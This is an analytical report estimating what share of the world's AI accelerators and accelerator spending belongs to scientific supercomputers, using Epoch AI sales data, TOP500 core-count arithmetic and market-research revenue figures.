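Epoch AI fitted a trend to sales from 2022 to 2025 and found that computing power was growing 3.3-fold a year (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1), or doubling every seven months. It puts growth at roughly 6-fold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had not recognised any Rubin sales by the quarter that ended in July 2026.

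Between 2024 and 2025, the totals above grew 2.6-fold in H100e but only 1.2-fold in chips (author's arithmetic, 13.3 ÷ 5.1 and 9.5 ÷ 7.9). If laboratories had bought the same number of the same chips in both years, their share of chips would have fallen by about a sixth and their share of H100e by more than three-fifths.

The table overstates growth from 2023 to 2024 because its 2023 data lack AMD, Amazon and Huawei. The combined total for Nvidia and Google rose from 2.3 to 6.0 million chips, and from 1.3 to 4.1 million H100e (author's sums). That is about 3.1-fold growth in computing power, compared with almost 4-fold in the table. Epoch believes the missing companies made less than 10 percent of chips in early 2024, but its own data for the first quarter suggest a larger share, with AMD and Huawei alone at 13 percent of H100e when Amazon is left out (author's arithmetic, 99,924 ÷ 792,486).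 A science share for 2023 calculated from the incomplete 2023 total will therefore probably be somewhat too high.

### Sold, running and made

Chips take time to install after they are sold. Epoch estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. That figure is total sales up to September, assuming that installation takes one quarter. With a lag of two quarters, only about 12 million would have been running. The evidence for the lag comes mostly from CoreWeave, an AI cloud company that reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and of "weeks" by the end of the year. But the lag from sale to use could be longer, because Nvidia can book a sale when it delivers to a server maker, well before the final customer has the machine. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between a sale by Nvidia and the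 chip's use by OpenAI.

Scientific machines usually enter public lists only once they are working, which can be after the quarter in which their chips were sold. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they grow about 26 percent a quarter (author's arithmetic, the fourth root of 2.5). If a supercomputer's chips were sold the quarter before it started up, comparing them with sales in the startup quarter would make its share of H100e about a fifth too small. AMD delivered most of El Capitan's chips in the second and third quarters of 2024, so their flow share should be calculated from sales in those quarters. A stock share should use the 16 million, since the scientific machines in the numerator are running too. Epoch does not subtract retired chips, but sales have grown so fast that this has little effect on the total.

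Production also differs from sales. In its separate dataset on chip components, Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held roughly 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025. Nvidia probably intended to sell them in China once the US government approved exports. The stock was equal to about 7 percent of the number of chips sold worldwide that year (author's arithmetic, 0.7 million ÷ 9.5 million). These chips would have counted toward a production cap, but they are not included in sales data.

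### The natural unit for a cap on factories

The component dataset tracks three inputs that a regulator could also measure inside a factory. Logic wafers are silicon discs that manufacturers cut into dies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to a die. Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory into one accelerator. Nearly all high-end accelerators use CoWoS, a packaging process run by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Packaging lines also use wafers, and their capacity is stated in wafers per month.

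TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. Assuming steady growth between the year-end figures, TSMC could package about 310,000 wafers in 2024 and 645,000 in 2025, a 2.1-fold increase (author's arithmetic from the midpoints, including 14,500 a month at the end of 2023). Packaging capacity grew faster than the number of chips but more slowly than their total computing power in H100e. Newer accelerators are larger and carry more memory, so each takes up more of a packaging wafer, but they also provide more computing power per unit of area.

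Packaging wafers would be the most natural unit for a cap on factories, because TSMC already plans in them and few chips other than high-end accelerators need this kind of packaging. A cap on advanced logic wafers would also restrict ordinary phone and PC processors, and so affect much more than AI. A cap on HBM would be harder to set from Epoch's supply figures, which are in dollars ($18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025), because prices change. A limit on the number of accelerators would be the easiest to explain, but it would encourage manufacturers to put more into each package, which the TPU figures suggest they already do.

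Even a cap on packaging wafers would let total H100e grow as designs improve, so a law that aims to limit computing power would also need a record of how many packages of each model are made. It would have to cover companies other than TSMC too, since the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes Cambricon's chips. An MI300A uses packaging capacity whether it runs a nuclear simulation or a chatbot, so a laboratory would gain nothing under such a cap by choosing chips that are poor at AI.

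### What the totals leave out

Epoch leaves out chips designed by Intel, Microsoft, Meta and startups such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. It believes these chips provide less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, though it describes its research on most of them as shallow. Their share of the number of chips could be larger, because Meta alone reports "hundreds of thousands" of accelerators, most of them probably weak older models. Epoch also leaves out Amazon's Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, as well as Nvidia's gaming cards and its cheaper L40 data-centre GPU.

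Intel's absence from the data matters more for science than for the world total. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi AI chips in 2025, and Epoch doubts that it succeeded. Aurora, one of the largest machines under the narrow definition, uses a different line of Intel GPUs, which the data also omit. A science share that counts Aurora's accelerators in the numerator must also add them to the denominator. The same applies to Frontier's MI250Xs, because the AMD data begin in 2024, two years after Frontier first topped the TOP500.

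Epoch AI has also estimated who owns the chips, dividing sales among the hyperscalers, xAI, Chinese customers and an "Other" category for everyone else. For Nvidia's chips, the estimate relies partly on the company's statements about its largest customers. "Other" includes national laboratories and universities outside China, along with smaller cloud companies and every other business that owns an accelerator. Epoch has not broken this category down in full, so its estimates do not give the science share directly. The five largest hyperscalers own 71 percent of AI computing power, which leaves at most 29 percent for science (author's arithmetic, 100 − 71). A tighter figure requires counting the scientific machines themselves.

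## Counting the accelerators in scientific supercomputers

Nobody publishes a census of the accelerators in scientific machines, but the TOP500 list contains enough information to build one. It gives each machine's processor model, usually its accelerator model, and its total number of cores. That total normally includes the small processing units inside each accelerator, so the number of accelerators can be calculated by division. Unless the text names another source, the author calculated the counts, estimates and shares below, and the core counts come from the June 2026 file that Meuer and colleagues compiled.

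### From cores to chips

Nvidia calls the units inside an accelerator streaming multiprocessors, AMD calls them compute units and Intel calls them Xe cores. The TOP500 adds them to the CPU cores, so:

nodes = listed cores ÷ (CPU cores per node + accelerators per node × units per accelerator)

JUPITER's accelerators are easy to count because each GH200 superchip joins one 72-core CPU to one GPU with 132 units. Dividing JUPITER's 4,801,344 cores by 204 (72 + 132) gives 23,536 superchips, the same number as in the climate study by Klocke and colleagues. Each of El Capitan's MI300As has 24 CPU cores and 228 GPU units, so the machine's 11,340,000 cores correspond to 45,000 accelerators, 1 percent more than the 44,500 cited earlier. A Frontier node has 64 CPU cores and four MI250Xs with 220 units each, or 944 in total, so Frontier's 9,066,176 cores correspond to 9,604 nodes and 38,416 accelerators.

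The division also tests the assumptions about each node, because a wrong one usually gives a fractional number of nodes. For Leonardo, the 108 units in a standard Nvidia A100 would give 3,932.7 nodes, while 124 units per chip gives exactly 3,456 nodes, or 13,824 accelerators. But the test can't settle the count for Harvard's Kempner machine, which comes out to a whole number of nodes with either one CPU per node (416 accelerators) or two (384). The tally uses 416.

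Of the 19 fastest machines on the June 2026 TOP500 list, the table lists the eleven that have accelerators and that TOP500 labels Research or Academic. A "unit" is a superchip, an MI300A or a whole node.

| Machine | Listed cores | Cores per unit | Accelerators per unit | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 9,264,128 | 872 | 6 | 63,744 |
| El Capitan | 11,340,000 | 252 | 1 | 45,000 |
| Frontier | 9,066,176 | 944 | 4 | 38,416 |
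| JUPITER | 4,801,344 | 204 | 1 | 23,536 |
| Leonardo | 1,824,768 | 528 | 4 | 13,824 |
| LUMI | 2,752,704 | 944 | 4 | 11,664 |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 2,121,600 | 204 | 1 | 10,400 |
| Isambard-AI phase 2 | 1,028,160 | 204 | 1 | 5,040 |
| Tuolumne | 1,161,216 | 252 | 1 | 4,608 |
| MareNostrum 5 | 663,040 | 592 | 4 | 4,480 |
| ABCI 3.0 | 479,232 | 1,152 | 8 | 3,328 |
| Total | | | | 224,040 |

### Where the method fails

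The figure for ABCI 3.0 is too low. Takano and colleagues report that the machine has 6,128 H200s, nearly twice the 3,328 implied by its core count. The operator apparently ran Linpack on only part of it. The score of 145.1 petaflops would be only 24 teraflops (trillion operations per second) per chip if all 6,128 had been used, but it is 44 with 3,328, close to the 42 of Helma, an H200 machine in Erlangen, Germany.

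Core counts describe a particular test run, so they can also change when the machine does not. In TOP500's table of mixed-precision results, El Capitan has 11,039,616 cores, or 43,808 accelerators. A higher count accompanies its later Linpack score of 1.809 exaflops, which TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) describes as a remeasurement. Errors of a few percent in accelerator counts are therefore normal even for a well-documented machine.

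Some commercial entries have bigger problems. A South Korean machine run by the internet company Kakao lists no accelerators and only 36,720 cores, which is 510 CPUs. Yet it scored 69.1 petaflops, slightly more than a machine at NHN Cloud with 2,040 Nvidia B200s in 255 two-CPU servers. Kakao's 510 CPUs would also fill 255 such servers, so its machine probably has 2,040 accelerators too. Recursion and Ahrefs submitted the same score from the same type of Nvidia server, but Recursion listed 40,320 cores and Ahrefs listed 73,584. Both entries work out at 63 servers and 504 GPUs if Recursion counted 66 units per GPU instead of 132.

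The tally excludes these commercial machines. Among the public machines, only RIKEN's small ROQUO system in Japan needed an unusual assumption, that each Blackwell GPU has 144 units rather than the usual 148. With 144, the system's core count divides evenly and gives 540 GPUs.

Core counts can also reveal mistakes in other sources. Nvidia describes KAIROS, a machine in Toulouse that leads the list in energy efficiency, as using a single Grace Hopper superchip. Its 13,056 cores correspond to 64 superchips, which is much more plausible for a machine that draws 46 kilowatts. Nvidia's claim that its technology runs 81 percent of the TOP500 can't be used to count GPUs. That share would be about 405 machines, but only 276 had any accelerators in June 2026. The claim also covers Nvidia's networking equipment, which connects 376 machines on the list.

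### National laboratories, universities and weather centres

The tally covers the 136 fastest machines of June 2026, all of which scored at least 15.9 petaflops. Of these, 54 have accelerators and are labeled Research or Academic. Together they hold 277,940 accelerators, and the eleven machines in the table above account for 81 percent of them.

| Operator | Machines | Accelerators | Share of total |
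|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian national laboratories | 6 | 112,564 | 40% |
| Other national and shared research centres | 25 | 90,432 | 33% |
| Weapons laboratories | 6 | 56,688 | 20% |
| Universities | 17 | 18,256 | 7% |
| Weather centres | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 54 | 277,940 | 100% |

TOP500 divides the same total into 242,252 accelerators for Research and 35,688 for Academic. The table counts a machine under universities only if one or more universities run it. It therefore leaves out Leonardo, which TOP500 classes as Academic but which the Italian computing consortium CINECA runs for users across Europe. University researchers can use far more computing power than the 7 percent counted under universities, because they can apply for time at most of the national centres.

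The weapons total consists of 54,000 accelerators at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia in the United States and 2,688 at the French atomic energy commission's site in Bruyères-le-Châtel. Without these weapons accelerators, the narrow definition covers 221,252 accelerators.

The wide definition adds nine machines owned by oil companies, with at least 55,648 accelerators, for a total of 333,588. Eni's three machines have 34,336, nearly twice as many as the 17 university machines combined. Its newest, HPC7, has 13,736, more than the 8,220 in all the tally's public research machines with a 2026 installation date.

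Only two of the 136 machines belong to a weather service, the Korea Meteorological Administration. These machines, Guru and Maru, each have 8,064 CPUs and no accelerators. TOP500 labels them Government, so a search for Research and Academic machines would miss them. Two machines at one agency are weak evidence that weather centres in general have few accelerators, though ECMWF's use of other organisations' supercomputers to develop a version of AIFS is consistent with that. Germany's climate computing centre has a listed machine with 176 GH200s, but it ranks 250th and is used for research rather than daily forecasting. For now, the middle definition therefore differs from the narrow one almost entirely because of weapons laboratories.

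Many large scientific machines have no accelerators, so a science share based on accelerators leaves out their computing. LineShine has 45,360 CPUs and Japan's Fugaku has 158,976. These two and twelve other CPU-only Research and Academic machines in the top 136 scored a combined 3,000 petaflops.

The tally excludes the 4,032 NEC vector engines in AOBA-S, a supercomputer at Tohoku University in Japan. Vector engines are chips that apply each instruction to a long row of numbers. They resemble accelerators, but TOP500 lists them as processors and the world totals do not include them. Counting them would raise the tally by 1.5 percent.

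### The smaller machines

According to TOP500, the whole list scored 18.73 exaflops in June. The top 136 machines account for 16.59 exaflops, which leaves 2.145 exaflops for the 364 machines ranked 137th to 500th.

We need three assumptions to estimate how many scientific accelerators these 364 machines hold. About 158 of them, or 43 percent, have accelerators (276 on the whole list minus 118 in the top 136). Research and Academic machines are also 43 percent of those with accelerators between ranks 20 and 136 (43 of 101). If both percentages apply to the performance of the 364 machines, the scientific ones with accelerators contribute about 396 petaflops.

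The number of chips depends on their age. A Hopper chip scores about 0.043 petaflops on Linpack and the older A100 about 0.011. The 396 petaflops could come from 9,000 Hopper chips or 36,000 A100s, or from 23,000 chips if each type supplied half the performance.

The slowest system on the list ran at 2.66 petaflops in June 2026. Reaching that speed takes about 60 Hopper chips or roughly 240 A100s, so even a sizeable university cluster of older chips can be too slow to appear. Tom's Hardware reports that the minimum had risen to 2.857 petaflops by November.

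Scores fall with rank so regularly that we can estimate what lies below the cutoff. A simple formula fits the lower part of the list:

score in petaflops = 2.66 × (500 ÷ rank)^1.375

The exponent comes from the scores at ranks 136 and 500. The formula predicts 9.9 petaflops at rank 192 and 6.9 at rank 250, where the actual scores are 9.86 and 6.75. Its total for ranks 137 to 500 is within about 4 percent of the actual total. At rank 5,000 it predicts 0.11 petaflops, equivalent to about three Hopper chips, fewer than in a typical eight-GPU server. The predicted scores for ranks 501 to 5,000 add up to about 2,050 petaflops. Under the same assumptions as before, scientific users would have about 22,000 accelerators in these systems, with a range of 9,000 to 35,000.

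This figure is probably too low, because it extends the list downwards but leaves out machines that were fast enough to qualify and never entered. Submitting a score takes time on a busy machine, and a university with a few hundred GPUs gains little from ranking 400th. The central estimate is therefore double the figure, or about 45,000, and the high estimate is 100,000. Both are judgements, because there is no public count of these clusters.

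### China and classified machines

China adds no accelerators to the tally because its only machines in the top 136, LineShine and the older Sunway TaihuLight, don't use them. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) counts 30 Chinese machines on the June list, and Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) counts 18 in November. For comparison, the United States had 163.

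China has had large machines that it did not submit. LineShine's entry gives 2025 as its installation year, but TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) calls it "a previously unlisted system" when it appeared in June 2026. A year earlier, Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* had noted the lack of new Chinese entries. LineShine has no accelerators, and other unlisted Chinese machines may have none either, so the low estimate for China is zero. The central estimate is 25,000 accelerators, about as many as JUPITER has, and the high estimate is 90,000, about twice as many as El Capitan has.

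Chinese machines can also use accelerators that are missing from the world totals. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) describes a new November TOP500 entry from China Telecom's cloud that uses MetaX accelerators. It belongs to a commercial cloud, so it does not affect the science count.

Classified machines outside China probably affect the count less, because American and French weapons laboratories submit scores for some of their largest systems. Intelligence agencies may have large unlisted machines, but code-breaking is not science under any of the three definitions. The high estimate for China leaves some room for unlisted weapons machines in other countries.

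### What the November 2026 list adds

The November 2026 TOP500 list had 27 new machines, breaking the previous record low "by a wide margin" (TOP500, 2026). The Next Platform called the new machines on the November 2025 list the weakest group since it began analysing only new machines in June 2024.

Two of the 27 systems matter for the count. The largest is HANGANG, at South Korea's KISTI supercomputing centre. Tom's Hardware reports that it uses GH200s and scored 342.6 petaflops. If its speed per chip matches that of Alps, which uses the same HPE platform and accelerator, HANGANG has about 8,200 accelerators. The other system is Lux, which Tom's Hardware reports has over 4,000 MI355Xs.

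Lux can be used to test how accurately scores predict chip counts. It reached 220.79 petaflops, according to The Vanguard USA. Zenith, a Cambridge machine with 576 MI355Xs, scored 34.77 petaflops. Dividing Lux's score by Zenith's speed per chip gives about 3,660 accelerators, roughly 9 percent fewer than Lux has. The estimate for HANGANG could be wrong by a similar amount.

About half of Lux's time goes to AMD, so only 2,000 of its accelerators count as scientific. Those and HANGANG's add about 10,200 accelerators to the count. The other 25 new machines cannot add much. The list's combined score rose by 0.84 exaflops, and the machines that dropped off had contributed about 0.07, so new machines added roughly 0.91 exaflops if no existing machine's score changed. HANGANG and Lux account for 0.56 of that. The remaining 0.35 is equivalent to about 8,000 Hopper chips, and scientific users probably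 own only some of that capacity.

The table adds up the estimates for the middle definition, in thousands of accelerators as of November 2026.

| Component | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 machines in the June top 136 | 278 | 278 | 278 |
| Ranks 137 to 500 | 9 | 23 | 36 |
| Rest of ABCI 3.0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Smaller or unsubmitted machines | 9 | 45 | 100 |
| Unlisted machines in China and unlisted weapons machines | 0 | 25 | 90 |
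| HANGANG and half of Lux | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 309 | 384 | 517 |

The counted machines make up nearly three-quarters of the central estimate, so even a large error in the allowances would not change its order of magnitude.

### Converting to H100-equivalents

Most scientific accelerators are older or less suited to AI than the chips that hyperscalers now buy, so the next table converts the 277,940 counted accelerators to H100e. The ratios for Hopper, the MI300A and the MI250X come from Epoch AI's data. The ratio for the A100 is its rated 8-bit speed divided by the H100's. The ratio of 2.5 for the newest chips is approximate.

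| Accelerator | Number, June 2026 | H100e each | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, GH200) | 77,388 | 1.00 | 77,400 |
| Intel Max | 65,736 | 0.61 | 40,100 |
| AMD MI300A | 52,960 | 0.99 | 52,400 |
| AMD MI250X | 52,712 | 0.19 | 10,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 26,948 | 0.32 | 8,600 |
| Nvidia Blackwell and AMD MI355X | 2,196 | 2.5 | 5,500 |
| Total | 277,940 | 0.70 | 194,000 |

Epoch AI's data don't include Intel's Max chips, so the ratio for those chips comes from the mixed-precision test in TOP500's June results, where each Aurora chip was about 61 percent as fast as each GH200 in JUPITER. Using Intel's own peak rating instead would give a ratio of about 0.85 and add 16,000 H100e to the total.

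The same test suggests that the official ratio is too low for the MI250X in scientific work. Per chip, Frontier ran at 93 percent of JUPITER's speed and LUMI at 60 percent. Both use MI250Xs, so the score must also depend on the network and the software, and the test cannot provide a precise ratio. But even LUMI's result is about three times the 0.19 in the table. Using 0.60 for every MI250X would raise the total to about 216,000 H100e.

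The 96 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks had 15.8 million H100e in November 2026, according to ITPro. The 54 public machines have 194,000 H100e, or 1.2 percent as much.

### The stock share

The world totals are for the end of 2025, so the stock share excludes the 2026 machines. That leaves about 366,000 scientific accelerators (291,000 to 499,000). The counted machines from that period average 0.68 H100e per accelerator, which gives a total of 249,000 H100e (198,000 to 339,000).

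About 16 million H100e were running worldwide at that point, so the science share was 1.6 percent. The range is 1.2 to 2.8 percent. The upper end uses the high count for scientific supercomputers and assumes that installation took two quarters, in which case 12 million H100e would have been running worldwide.

Measured in chips, the share is about 2.0 percent, with a range of 1.6 to 2.7. The denominator of 18.4 million consists of 17.3 million chips sold from 2023 to September 2025, about 1 million sold in 2022, and 0.1 million Intel and AMD chips that are in scientific machines but not in the sales data. The estimate for 2022 assumes that the 0.3 million H100e sold that year were all A100s. The denominator omits sales before 2022, so the true share is probably slightly lower.

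By the end of 2026, scientific supercomputers may hold only about 0.6 percent of the world's stock of AI accelerators, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). This estimate divides the 273,000 H100e in scientific supercomputers, including the known 2026 machines, by the 43 million running worldwide (20 million sold by the end of 2025 plus a projected 23 million in the first nine months of 2026).

### The flow share

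The flow share divides the accelerators in machines that TOP500 lists as installed in a given year by world sales in that year. The percentages below allow for missing machines. The central estimate multiplies the counted accelerators by 1.34, the ratio of the central total to the counted total without the November additions. The same ratio is 1.08 for the low estimate and 1.82 for the high estimate. The ranges pair the low multiplier with the high world total and the high multiplier with the low world total. For 2023, the denominator also includes the Intel and AMD chips in the counted machines.

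| Installation year | Accelerators counted | H100e counted | Share of chips | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 96,144 | 51,700 | 5.4% (3.4–9.3) | 5.2% (3.4–9.0) |
| 2024 | 80,008 | 79,500 | 1.4% (0.8–2.5) | 2.1% (1.4–3.5) |
| 2025 | 39,396 | 40,100 | 0.6% (0.4–0.9) | 0.4% (0.3–0.7) |
| 2023–2025 together | 215,548 | 171,300 | 1.5% (0.9–2.5) | 1.2% (0.8–1.9) |
| 2026, known machines only | 18,400 | 24,000 | 0.15% | 0.07% |

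A single machine supplied most of the accelerators counted in each of the three years from 2023 to 2025 (Aurora two-thirds in 2023, El Capitan 56 percent in 2024 and JUPITER 60 percent in 2025), so the three-year average is the most reliable row. The 2023 share is somewhat too high because that year's world total is incomplete. The 2026 row is not adjusted for missing machines and will rise as operators submit systems they installed late in the year.

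Installation dates add another uncertainty. If Intel delivered most of Aurora's accelerators in 2022, they would count toward that year's sales. Without Aurora, the average share of chips for 2023 to 2025 would fall from 1.5 to 1.0 percent.

The choice of definition has a smaller effect on the average, which is 1.1 percent of chips under the narrow definition and about 1.6 percent under the wide one, using the same multiplier. But it matters a great deal in 2024, because weapons laboratories installed 56,688 of the 80,008 accelerators counted that year. The narrow share was therefore only 0.4 percent of chips.

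## What vendor revenue and market research show

Counting machines on the TOP500 misses clusters whose owners never submit a Linpack score. Sales figures can include these clusters because suppliers record the revenue either way. Among market-research firms, Hyperion Research and Intersect360 Research estimate spending on HPC and AI, and IDC estimates spending on all servers. None of their headline figures isolates scientific users' spending on accelerators, so we have to start from a broader total and subtract other spending.

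### Three measures of the market

Hyperion's market total is the closest to a figure for scientific computing. In May 2026, Joseph and colleagues put 2025 sales of on-premises HPC and AI servers (those at the buyer's own site) at just under $30 billion. Their slide gives the year as 2026, but this must be a misprint, because its heading is about 2025 and ServerNews' *Hyperion Research* gives $29.4 billion for that year. ServerNews also lists the other parts of the market.

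| Hyperion's HPC and AI market, 2025 | Spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| On-premises servers | 29.4 |
| Storage | 12.8 |
| Cloud computing | 12.4 |
| Applications | 9.3 |
| Services | 3.5 |
| Middleware | 3.2 |
| Total (author's sum) | 70.6 |

Only the first row includes accelerators that the users own. Hyperion's widely quoted "over $70 billion" includes disks and software licences, so a calculation that starts from it would count spending on those as spending on chips.

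Machines costing $10 million to $150 million brought in $9.5 billion of the $29.4 billion in server revenue, or about a third. Hyperion also divides sales by "vertical", which can be an industry or a type of institution. Five verticals each spent more than $2 billion in 2025, and two of those each spent more than $4 billion.

Intersect360 Research measures a much larger market, all the data-centre infrastructure that serves AI. It put that market at $193 billion in 2024, of which hyperscalers spent $121 billion. Its total for 2025 was more than $300 billion, including $71.6 billion for enterprise AI, the segment that now includes HPC. Hyperscalers and AI clouds together spent about $216 billion, according to Techzine's *Investments in AI data centers to total 27.5 billion in 2026*. The enterprise figure is 24 percent of $300 billion (author's arithmetic), but it covers every company that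 runs AI on its own servers, so it is a poor measure of spending by laboratories. A rival firm, 451 Research, arrived at a similar total for 2025, $337 billion, according to S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026).

*Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports server revenue of $444.1 billion in 2025, 80.4 percent more than in 2024. IDC's total includes ordinary servers, but servers with GPUs brought in more than half of the revenue in the fourth quarter. In that quarter, 53 percent of revenue went to manufacturers that sell directly to large buyers rather than through brands such as Dell and HPE.

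IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) puts second-quarter 2026 revenue at $87.4 billion for GPU servers and $27.5 billion for servers with other accelerators, including custom AI chips. Together these made up 69 percent of the market (author's arithmetic, 114.9 ÷ 166.3). Revenue from GPU servers rose 28.1 percent in a year even though shipments fell 10.8 percent, because the average price rose from about $118,600 to $170,200. Growth in spending is therefore poor evidence that the number of machines grew.

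### What the suppliers disclose

Company accounts are less help than market research. The revenue figures that Nvidia and AMD publish don't show what laboratories bought.

HPE built El Capitan, Frontier and many other large scientific machines. CIO Dive reports that HPE had $4.9 billion of server revenue in one quarter of 2025 and $1.6 billion from "AI systems", but neither figure isolates supercomputers, some of which have no accelerators. Multiplying that quarter's AI systems revenue by four gives $6.4 billion a year, close to the $6.5 billion of HPC and AI server sales that Hyperion attributes to HPE for 2025. The match is probably a coincidence, since HPE also sells AI systems to cloud companies, whose purchases Hyperion excludes.

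HPE's accounts were still hard to read in June 2026. In *HPE Catches Its First GenAI Wave With Enterprises, Sovereigns, And Neoclouds*, Prickett Morgan (2026) complained that the company "danced around its numbers". He could infer only that traditional servers had far outsold machines with GPUs in the latest quarter. The customers named in the title are companies, governments building national AI capacity and AI clouds.

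AMD's deal with the US Department of Energy for two supercomputers, the first of which is Lux, is worth $1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. That sum covers whole machines and several years of work. Even if all of it had been spent on accelerators in 2025, it would have been about 0.5 percent of the world's accelerator spending that year (author's arithmetic, using the $213 billion estimated below).

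### From server revenue to a science share

The estimate below multiplies Hyperion's $29.4 billion by three fractions: the share spent by public scientific buyers, the share of their spending that goes to servers with accelerators, and the share of those servers' price that pays for the accelerators. Dividing the result by world accelerator revenue gives science's share of accelerator spending in 2025, under the middle definition.

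**Public buyers.** Hyperion's most useful breakdown by buyer covers cloud spending. Its forecast for 2025, distributed by IBM, is $872 million for government laboratories, $407 million for universities and $813 million for defence. Eleven categories, including these three, total $9.8 billion (author's sum), so laboratories and universities account for 13 percent, or 21 percent with defence.

Those percentages are too low for on-premises servers, because public institutions rent less of their computing than companies do. Snell puts the cloud's share of work at about 7.5 percent for public users and 24 percent for companies. If spending is proportional to work, which is only roughly true, public users spend about $12.30 on premises for every dollar they spend on the cloud (92.5 ÷ 7.5), and companies spend about $3.20 (76 ÷ 24). Applying those ratios to the cloud forecast puts the public share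 of on-premises spending at 37 percent without defence and 51 percent with it. This calculation treats all biological research as commercial, although public institutes do some of it.

The middle definition gives a share between these two results, since it includes weapons laboratories but not the armed forces' other computing. But Hyperion's server total includes the AI-centric servers that it added in 2024, and companies probably bought most of them. These servers made up 27 percent of the total in 2023, according to Joseph and colleagues. If public buyers bought none of them, the lower result falls from 37 to 27 percent. The central estimate is 40 percent, with a range of 27 to 51. As a rough check, if government laboratories and universities are the two verticals that each spent over $4 billion, they account for at least 27 percent of server revenue (8 ÷ 29.4).

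**Servers with accelerators.** Snell reports that 32 percent of installed HPC-AI nodes have accelerators, and that users expect that share to reach 45 percent in two years. Multiplying revenue by 32 percent would understate the revenue from nodes with accelerators, because they cost far more than those without. IDC put the average price of a server without accelerators at about $9,800 in the second quarter of 2025, a twelfth of the price of a GPU server.

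Hyperion's data, reported by ServerNews, allow a better calculation. Suppliers shipped about 500,000 HPC nodes in 2025, down from 2.2 million in 2021, while average revenue per node rose from $10,000 to more than $50,000. If 68 percent of the 2025 nodes had only CPUs and cost $9,800 each, they brought in $3.3 billion, or 11 percent of server revenue. But nodes for simulation usually have better processors and more memory than an average server. At $20,000 each, the CPU-only nodes would have brought in $6.8 billion, or 23 percent. Nodes with accelerators would then account for 77 to 89 percent of server revenue.

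The central estimate of 80 percent implies an average of $147,000 per accelerated node ($23.5 billion ÷ 160,000). This is plausible because it falls between IDC's GPU-server prices for mid-2025 and mid-2026. The range extends down to 65 percent because public buyers, particularly weather centres, still buy large machines without accelerators.

**World accelerator revenue.** Epoch AI's data add up to $60.1 billion of accelerator spending in the fourth quarter of 2025. According to IDC, that quarter brought in 28 percent of the year's server revenue ($125.3 billion of $444.1 billion). If accelerators made up the same share of server revenue all year, world spending on them was $213 billion in 2025 (60.1 × 444.1 ÷ 125.3). That assumption could be wrong in either direction, so the range is $180 billion to $240 billion.

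**Accelerators' share of the price.** IDC's growth rates imply that accelerated servers brought in 70 percent of server revenue in the second quarter of 2025 ($76.4 billion of $109.4 billion). The same share of the whole year's server revenue is $310 billion, and the $213 billion for accelerators is 69 percent of that. Accelerators' share is probably lower in scientific machines. Snell reports that four GPUs per node is the most common arrangement in HPC-AI, while many commercial AI servers have eight, so a scientific node spreads the cost of its CPUs, memory and network connections over fewer accelerators. The central estimate for scientific machines is 60 percent, with a range of 50 to 70 percent.

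The table puts these factors together. Its last column shows the science share at each end of that row's range, with the other factors held fixed. All the figures are the author's estimates except Hyperion's $29.4 billion, and the 10 percent margin on that figure is a judgement.

| Factor, 2025 | Central | Range | Running result | Science share across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC and AI server revenue | $29.4 billion | $26.5–32.3 billion | $29.4 billion | 2.4–2.9% |
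| Public scientific buyers | 40% | 27–51% | $11.8 billion | 1.8–3.4% |
| Spent on servers with accelerators | 80% | 65–90% | $9.4 billion | 2.2–3.0% |
| Accelerators' part of the price | 60% | 50–70% | $5.6 billion | 2.2–3.1% |
| World accelerator revenue | $213 billion | $180–240 billion | 2.6% | 2.4–3.1% |

Scientific users accounted for an estimated 2.6 percent of accelerator spending in 2025. If every factor in the estimate were wrong in the same direction, the share could be as low as 1.0 percent or as high as 5.8 percent. Independent errors would partly cancel, so a more realistic range is 1.6 to 3.8 percent. The split between public and commercial buyers is the largest source of uncertainty and has the least direct evidence.

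The estimate leaves out rented chips. Including them, based on the cloud shares in Snell's data, would raise it to about 2.9 percent (2.65 ÷ 0.925).

### Why the raw ratio is not the science share

Hyperion's figure for 2025 server revenue is about 6.6 percent of IDC's ($29.4 billion ÷ $444.1 billion). This is not the science share of accelerators, because companies account for more than half of Hyperion's figure and much of the rest went to CPUs, memory and complete nodes without accelerators. Only about 19 percent of the $29.4 billion was public scientific spending on accelerators ($5.6 billion).

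IDC's total also includes spending on things other than accelerators, but accelerators make up a larger share of it, about 48 percent (213 ÷ 444.1), compared with 19 percent of the $29.4 billion total. Counting only accelerators in both totals cuts the ratio to about two-fifths of its original size (0.19 ÷ 0.48), from 6.6 to 2.6 percent. Correcting only IDC's total would be worse than correcting neither, because it would raise the ratio to 14 percent ($29.4 billion ÷ $213 billion).

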